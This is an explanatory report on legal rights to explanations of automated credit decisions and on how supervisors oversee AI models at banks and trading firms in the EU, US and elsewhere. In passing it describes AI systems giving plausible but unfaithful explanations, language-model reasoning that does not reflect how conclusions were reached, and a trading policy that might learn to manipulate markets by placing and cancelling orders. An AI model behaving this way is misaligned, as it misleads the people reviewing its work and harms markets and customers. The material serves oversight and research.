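In the European Union, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that phrase on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's credit too weak. The customer asked Dun & Bradstreet how it reached that result. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information Dun & Bradstreet disclosed suggested good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

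The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation is enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is effectively a counterfactual explanation.

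The word "actually" means this requires a faithful explanation, since a description of how credit scores generally work would not meet it. But the customer can't rerun the model to check a counterfactual, and the judgment doesn't settle which counterfactual the company should present if several are true.

Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court held that a company relying on a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot rule out access in all such cases, though the Court did not order companies to publish their algorithms. This procedure gives the authority or court a chance to compare the explanation with the real calculation, which the applicant could not do alone.

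The judgment also matters for stacked systems because it placed the duty on the company that produced the score. In an earlier case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court had held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. An applicant can then ask the bureau what lowered the score. If a bank's model uses the score as one of many inputs, it is less clear that the score counts as a decision, and the bank may not know how the bureau calculated it.

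### Two newer European rights

The Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) gives borrowers a more specific right. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, but not mortgages. When a lender's assessment of a borrower involves automated processing of personal data, the borrower can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The borrower can also give their view and ask the lender to review the decision. A lender that refuses a loan must inform the applicant without delay and, where relevant, disclose that the assessment was automated. EU member states must apply these rules from 20 November 2026 through their own laws, so the details may vary by country.

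Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people another right when a lender bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system and the decision significantly harms them. They can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk.

The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law, in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk duties for these systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, so it is debatable whether the postponement covers it. But Article 86 depends on systems being classified as high-risk, so it is unlikely to help applicants much until the classification rules apply.

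The three European rights overlap. Suppose a bank's model rates an applicant as risky, and an employee then refuses a €20,000 car loan.

- Under the GDPR, the right depends on how much the employee contributed. If the employee only confirmed the model's result, the decision still counts as automated, but a genuine review of the file may take it outside the rule.
- The Consumer Credit Directive applies either way, because automated processing was part of the assessment.
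- Article 86 doesn't require a fully automated decision either, but it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It may therefore matter most for credit outside the directive, such as mortgages.

None of these texts prescribes a baseline or a test for the explanation, though the older American commentary is more precise on these points than the European rules.

### When the lender chooses the explanation

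Lenders therefore have considerable freedom in how they explain a refusal, and an interest in what the explanation says. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this combination makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable for much of what transparency laws are meant to achieve.

Bordt and colleagues distinguish between situations where everyone involved wants an accurate explanation and situations where their interests conflict. An engineer debugging a model wants the truth, because a flattering explanation makes faults harder to find. A lender explaining a refusal may prefer reasons that are hard to dispute and reveal little about its model, while the applicant wants grounds for a challenge. Bordt and colleagues show that the explanation of a single decision can change with the method, its settings and the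 data used for comparison. For complex models, no accepted standard identifies which explanation is correct, so the lender can pick the one that suits it without making a false statement.

In the invented scorecard example, if the lender expected complaints about how it calculates debt relative to income, it could remove that reason from the list simply by comparing applicants with those who barely passed. The notice would still follow a method that the CFPB commentary accepts. The applicant could not tell, because they would never see the other list. Explanations can also be manipulated deliberately, which is a more serious problem than a choice between honest methods.

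Bordt and colleagues don't think auditors solve the problem. An auditor who sees only the explanations has little to check them against, and one with full access to the model can test it directly and has little need for the explanations. Bordt and colleagues would rather lenders used inherently interpretable models, or outsiders tested the models' behaviour.

The argument is strong where a lender can choose a method case by case. It is somewhat weaker where the lender has to use the same method for everyone, because a baseline that hides an awkward reason for one applicant may reveal it for another. The FinRegLab results also suggest that, once related features are combined, good tools leave less room for choice than the argument implies. But a lender can still choose the method that suits it best across all its applicants, and even an interpretable scorecard allowed two lawful lists of reasons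 in the example above. Regulators could reduce this freedom by requiring lenders to fix the method and baseline before seeing any results, and to keep enough records for someone else to rerun a refusal.

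## What supervisors require of banks and trading firms, and the methods firms use

US law entitles a refused borrower to specific reasons, but it gives nobody a comparable right when a bank's model buys shares. Bank supervisors focus on model risk management, which covers how a bank chooses, tests and monitors its models. Supervisors of trading firms focus on stopping algorithms from disrupting the market. Explanations play a fairly small part in both kinds of supervision.

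### The American guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the three federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, the guidance that had shaped model risk management in US banks since 2011, with the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The regulators are the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also matter to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models. It does not cover independent hedge funds or trading firms.

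A "model" in this guidance is a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. The bank decides how closely to examine each one, depending on its complexity, its purpose and how much business relies on it. Validation has three parts:

- To assess conceptual soundness, validators examine the model's design, assumptions and data. If its theory is hard to evaluate, they can use interpretability measures or compare it with other models.
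- Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what actually happened.
- Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs well as products, clients and markets change.

SHAP values would presumably count as an interpretability measure, but such measures are only one option, and the guidance contains no test of whether they are right. A bank could instead compare a neural network with a scorecard. Similar estimates for most applicants would be reassuring about the network's behaviour, but the two models could still be using different features. Outcomes analysis doesn't check the explanation either, since a model can be accurate while the explanation of its outputs is false.

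The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning review by experts who are independent of the model's developers and influential enough to get it changed. Such an expert could ask for a deletion test or a swap test, but the bank doesn't have to run one. The guidance isn't enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. Regulators can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of law or unsafe practices.

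The OCC withdrew some more explicit language on explanations at the same time. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe a 2021 OCC handbook booklet on models whose soundness is hard to evaluate. It called for a decision on whether such a model was explainable enough for its particular use, and for examiners to check whether banks' risk ratings took explainability into account. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the new guidance, rescinded that booklet and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models.

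### A stack that is only partly covered

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". To see how this exclusion affects a stacked system, suppose a large bank's trading desk ran the invented carmaker stack.

| Component | Does the guidance cover it? |
|---|---|
| Language model that scores the news | No, because it is generative AI |
| Deep network that forecasts the return | Yes |
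| Policy that chooses the order | Unclear |
| Risk limit that caps the holding | Probably not, because it is a fixed rule |

The guidance clearly covers only the forecaster. The policy is a borderline case. It generates no text, so it isn't generative AI in the usual sense, but a regulator might call it "agentic" because it places its own orders, and the guidance doesn't define that word. It is also debatable whether an order for 1,000 shares is an "estimate".

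The news score still receives some scrutiny as input data for the forecaster, because the quality of a model's inputs is part of its risk. If another company supplies the score, the guidance on third-party products also applies, since it covers purchased data as well as complete models. Banks should also consider the combined risk of models that depend on one another, and the footnote says they should find suitable controls for excluded tools through their general risk management. A careful bank would therefore test the language model anyway, but a less careful one could validate the forecaster on past news scores without checking how they were produced.

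Suppose the supplier then updates the language model, and headlines that used to score 0.6 now score 0.3. The forecaster itself is unchanged, so its validation report still looks correct. Monitoring might eventually reveal a problem, for instance if the share of forecasts with the right direction fell from 55% to 52%. But to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the bank would need about

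$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45} + 0.842\sqrt{0.52 \times 0.48}}{0.55 - 0.52}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}700$$

independent forecasts. For one share with one forecast a day, that takes nearly seven years, and longer if the forecasts overlap, as five-day forecasts do. Running 50 saved headlines through the old and new versions would reveal the change the same afternoon.

Even this comparison shows only that the score has changed. In the earlier swap test, the purchase stayed at 400 shares with a score of 0.3, but finding that out requires testing the whole chain, not just validating the forecaster.

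### New questions about language models and agents

In April the OCC wrote that the agencies planned to publish a request for information on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future." That request does not seem to have appeared by mid-November 2026. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* covers a separate request, about how the FDIC examines banks' technology and security.

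Meanwhile, the OCC has dealt with part of the gap on its own. Its *Super Intelligence* (2026), published on 4 November, is a framework for its bank examiners. "Super intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI in general, so the framework isn't limited to unusually powerful systems. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), it covers market activities as well as credit decisions. The news-scoring model in a national bank's trading stack would therefore fall within it. But the framework creates no new duties, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it.

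Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) describes how examiners can place each use of AI in one of four risk tiers. They consider seven factors: the consequences of a decision, whether it is reversible, its impact on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, explainability, and provenance. Technical sophistication matters less, so an agent that follows simple rules but can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

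In Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the explainability factor is whether someone can trace an output to a rationale good enough for legal duties such as adverse action notices. This standard is demanding in lending because a notice must name the factors the lender actually used. A trade requires no such notice, so an examiner has no equivalent legal standard for judging a trading agent's reasons. The agent's memo might seem to explain the order even if nothing in the memo affected it.

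The framework is more useful on testing. In describing it, National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* warns that ordinary validation may not be enough for systems that change often, give varying outputs or rely on outside models. The OCC encourages banks to test whether a system responds differently to similar prompts. Such a test could show a bank how much a language model's news scores vary between calls, but not which score led to a particular order.

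Examiners should also check that human oversight works in practice. A reviewer needs the expertise, information and authority to reject what the system proposes, and a formal approval given by just clicking a button may not count. A reviewer who sees only a persuasive trade memo that omits the real cause of an order lacks the necessary information, even if they have the expertise and authority.

The National Law Review's account, *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, adds that banks should consider keeping records to reconstruct significant AI actions. A log of orders and approvals may be enough to reconstruct what happened, but a swap test would also need the original inputs, the model versions and any random draws.

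Supervisors are already asking about such records, according to unnamed people interviewed by Reuters (*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, Khaleej Times, 2026). All three federal agencies have asked banks whether they can track and audit the decisions of AI agents, and how they would shut the agents down. Those questions centred on cybersecurity, so they reveal little about trading. State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own new framework, which provides questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026).

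### Rules in other countries

Unlike American regulators, the British, Canadian and Singaporean regulators have not excluded generative AI. Under the UK's principles for banks, published in 2023, a lack of explainability is one factor that makes a model complex, and therefore riskier. Under the same principles, people who use a model should know its strengths and limits.

Canada's regulator expected validators to make sure that the relevant people could understand a model, in the draft guideline that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed. The regulator has since published a final version, which takes effect in May 2027 and explicitly includes AI methods in its definition of a model. Singapore's central bank reported in 2024 that no established methods existed for explaining the outputs of generative AI, but in November 2025 it proposed guidelines on AI risk that include generative AI and agents.

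An explanation can be understandable without being faithful. Portelli's small decision trees were easy to read but often wrong about what the trading agents did, and a validator who asked only whether people understood them might have approved them.

Countries differ more sharply over models bought from another company. The United Arab Emirates does not consider such a model fit for purpose unless the firm fully understands it. Taken literally, this would rule out any closed language model, because customers don't know how the supplier trained it. Japan allows validation based on the best available information. The old American guidance let banks rely more on benchmarking and sensitivity analysis, which means changing inputs and observing the effect. Sensitivity analysis can test faithfulness directly, since deletion tests work the same way. It can show whether a news score responds to the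 carmaker's delivery targets even if the supplier discloses nothing about the model.

Swiss supervisors look more closely at explainability when a firm has to justify its decisions to investors, clients, employees, auditors or the supervisors themselves. They want to understand what drives the system or how it behaves under different conditions. Examining behaviour under different conditions is close to a test by intervention, though it concerns the system's general behaviour more than a single trade.

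One existing rule may favour plausibility. When European banks use their own models to calculate capital for credit risk, the results must be "plausible and intuitive". Dutch supervisors have pointed out that an AI model's estimate can seem unintuitive but turn out to be more accurate than a traditional model's. A bank might then have to reject the better estimate or look for an explanation that makes it seem intuitive.

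### Allowing models that nobody can fully explain

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues wrote their September 2025 paper for the Financial Stability Institute, which advises supervisors and is part of the Bank for International Settlements. The paper contributes to the debate but does not set rules. They warn that post-hoc explanations may not represent a model's actual decision, may not apply beyond the data used to produce them, and can be plausible but misleading. There is also no generally accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct. They add that a language model's written chain of reasoning doesn't necessarily reflect how the model reached its conclusion.

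They also find it ironic that, under existing rules, explainability matters most for the least explainable models. Supervisors expect the most thorough checks on the riskiest models, and a lack of explainability can contribute to a high risk rating.

Even so, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that banning such models could deprive banks and customers of real benefits. Their alternative would work roughly like this:

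1. The bank justifies choosing a complex model by showing how much better it performs than simpler ones, including in scenarios with very different inputs.
2. If the advantage is clear and large, and the model falls only a little short of the required explainability, the supervisor can grant a waiver.
3. In return, the bank accepts safeguards, such as frequent tests of whether results are repeatable, continuous monitoring, human oversight and circuit breakers that halt the model in extreme conditions. If the model could do serious harm, the bank must also be ready to stop using it quickly.

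Much would depend on the simpler model chosen for comparison in the first step. Pratama and Tseng's ensemble caught 109 more defaults than logistic regression, which might support a waiver, but only six more than a random forest. Supervisors would need to require a strong comparison model, or banks could justify a complex model by comparing it with a simpler one they had made little effort to improve.

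The safeguards limit harm, but they don't make an explanation more faithful. Pratama and Tseng's system, for example, would pass a repeatability test by producing the same wrong text every time. Human oversight would help only if the overseer checked the text against the attributions, and the attributions against how the ensemble behaves on altered applications.

For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could allow complex models only for certain kinds of risk, or apply a stricter output floor. Under the output floor in Basel III, the international standard for bank capital, a bank's total risk-weighted assets (its assets adjusted for risk) can't fall below 72.5% of the figure from standard formulas, whatever its own models calculate.

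Suppose the standard formulas give a bank $100 million of risk-weighted assets, while its AI model gives $50 million. In the table, the bank must hold capital equal to 8% of the final figure, and 85% is an example of a stricter floor.

| Rule | Risk-weighted assets | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| No floor | $50 million | $4.0 million |
| Floor of 72.5% | $72.5 million | $5.8 million |
| Floor of 85% | $85 million | $6.8 million |

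The stricter floor protects the bank if the model is badly wrong, even if nobody has found the error. But if the model is right, the bank has to hold an extra $2.8 million and has less reason to develop such models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues prefer limited use to a ban because they want to preserve some of that incentive. The Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has already used machine learning to calculate capital for credit risk.

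A trading firm could similarly give an opaque policy only a small share of the fund's money. The cap on the carmaker holding already also limits the loss from a bad purchase, whether or not anyone can explain why the policy bought the shares.

### What trading rules require

The European Union regulates algorithmic trading mainly through the MiFID II directive. Its rules on algorithmic trading apply when a computer determines details of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human involvement. They clearly cover a stack that sends its own orders, but largely exclude an agent that writes a memo for a trader who then decides and enters the order by hand.

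A technical standard called RTS 6 sets out what investment firms must do:

- Before using an algorithm, the firm tests that it doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it still works in stressed markets. Its first live use must have preset limits.
- Automatic checks block orders with an extreme price, value or size.
- Staff monitor trading in real time, and the system must raise alerts within five seconds of a problem.
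- A kill function lets the firm cancel all its outstanding orders immediately. The firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, was responsible for each order.
- The firm reviews and validates its trading systems every year, and records who made and approved each material change to the software.

Compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work. Regulators can ask for a description of a firm's strategies and trading limits, and high-frequency traders must keep detailed order records for five years. The UK kept similar rules when it left the EU.

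None of this requires a firm to give a reason for each trade. The duty to identify the responsible algorithm comes closest. For the carmaker purchase, a regulator would learn which system placed the order for 400 shares, but not whether the news affected the order. The strategy description may not help much either. A firm might honestly write that its policy "buys on good news" because the developers intended that, even if the policy learned to trade mainly on price patterns.

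The ban on unintended behaviour is also harder to apply to a learned policy than to a hand-written program. A programmer who writes "sell equal amounts each day" can check whether the program does so. The designers of a reinforcement-learning agent may have specified only a reward and some limits, so many trading rules would fit their intentions. For the ban to be meaningful, the firm has to list behaviour it would not accept from the agent, such as selling shares to itself or sending thousands of orders and quickly cancelling them.

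In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule requires brokers that connect to exchanges, or give clients access to them, to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, also requires brokers to supervise their business, including their algorithms. FINRA's 2026 oversight report warns that the multi-step reasoning of AI agents can make outcomes hard to trace or explain, but it doesn't add a duty to explain every order.

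If the policy tries to buy 100,000 carmaker shares instead of 1,000, the size limit rejects the order, and nobody needs to know what went wrong. But an order for the usual 1,000 shares at a normal price passes every check, even if the policy placed it because it had learned a meaningless pattern in the calendar. The fund may lose money on that order, but the market isn't harmed, and the main purpose of these rules is to prevent harm to the market.

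The reason for a policy's orders matters more when the policy may be manipulating the market. A policy might learn to place and cancel large orders because this moves the price in its favour. RTS 6 requires automated surveillance for signs of manipulation, but surveillance only detects a suspicious pattern, not the reason for it. To test whether the policy relies on its own effect on prices, a firm could retrain it in a simulator where cancelled orders do not move them. If the policy still cancels orders, the cancellations probably have another cause.

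Such an investigation needs more than the required order records, because these include details such as the time, price and quantity of an order, but not the news score, the forecast or the language model's prompt. The log of software changes shows which version of the firm's own code was running. It may not show an update by the company that supplies the language model, unless the firm also records the supplier's model version.

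### Which methods firms report using

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed UK financial firms about AI in 2024. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the most widely used explanation methods were SHAP and feature importance, a general ranking of how much a model relies on each input. Half of the respondents only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because other companies had supplied the models. Surveys by other regulators and by the industry also found that firms combine several methods. European banks, for example, mentioned counterfactual explanations.

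These surveys cover finance broadly and don't show how trading firms explain a chain of models. The Dutch markets regulator found machine learning widespread in 2023 in the algorithms of firms that trade with their own money. But a firm that reports using SHAP may have applied it only to a forecaster, and not to the language model before it or the policy after it.

Widespread use of explanation methods isn't evidence of faithfulness either. A lender using any of the tools that Blattner and colleagues tested, good or poor, could truthfully report that it uses an explanation method. Surveyors would learn more by asking which parts of a system the explanation covers, what baseline it uses, and whether the firm has changed the supposedly important inputs to see if the decision changes. Supervisors could ask the same questions during an examination.

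Interviews can at least show why firms want explanations. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2025), Evite, Svetlova and Bucur interviewed 20 finance professionals between April and November 2025, for 30 to 60 minutes each, to learn how explainability ranked against accuracy, compliance, cost and speed. The group included senior executives, developers and regulators in several regions.

The interviewees treated accuracy and compliance as basic conditions and saw a system without them as a liability, however transparent it was. Cost and speed determined whether a system was practical. Ease of understanding was a "gateway to adoption" because it affected whether people trusted a system, used it and felt able to defend its decisions.

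Twenty interviews can identify common concerns but not measure how many professionals share them. They also record what people say they value, which may differ from what they would choose if offered a more accurate but opaque model. The ranking still suggests that firms need both accuracy and explainability. A clear explanation doesn't make up for inaccurate results, and staff may not use an accurate system if they can't justify its decisions to a client or supervisor.

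Evite and colleagues chose to study how easy explanations are to understand rather than their technical quality. This suits their question, but their results provide little evidence about faithfulness. Staff may find a system easier to defend because its explanations are plausible, even if they are false. The researchers recognise this danger in the newer practice of using language models to turn SHAP values or policy rules into text for staff. Phi-2's letter about the refused business loan was an example of how that can go wrong.

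They also note that exact Shapley values can take too long to calculate for trading and fraud detection, where decisions are urgent. How much this matters depends on who needs the explanation. Even the sampled estimate for the carmaker stack takes a little over an hour. That is far too slow for a trader who has to approve the order before it goes out, but a compliance officer reviewing the order the next morning could use it.
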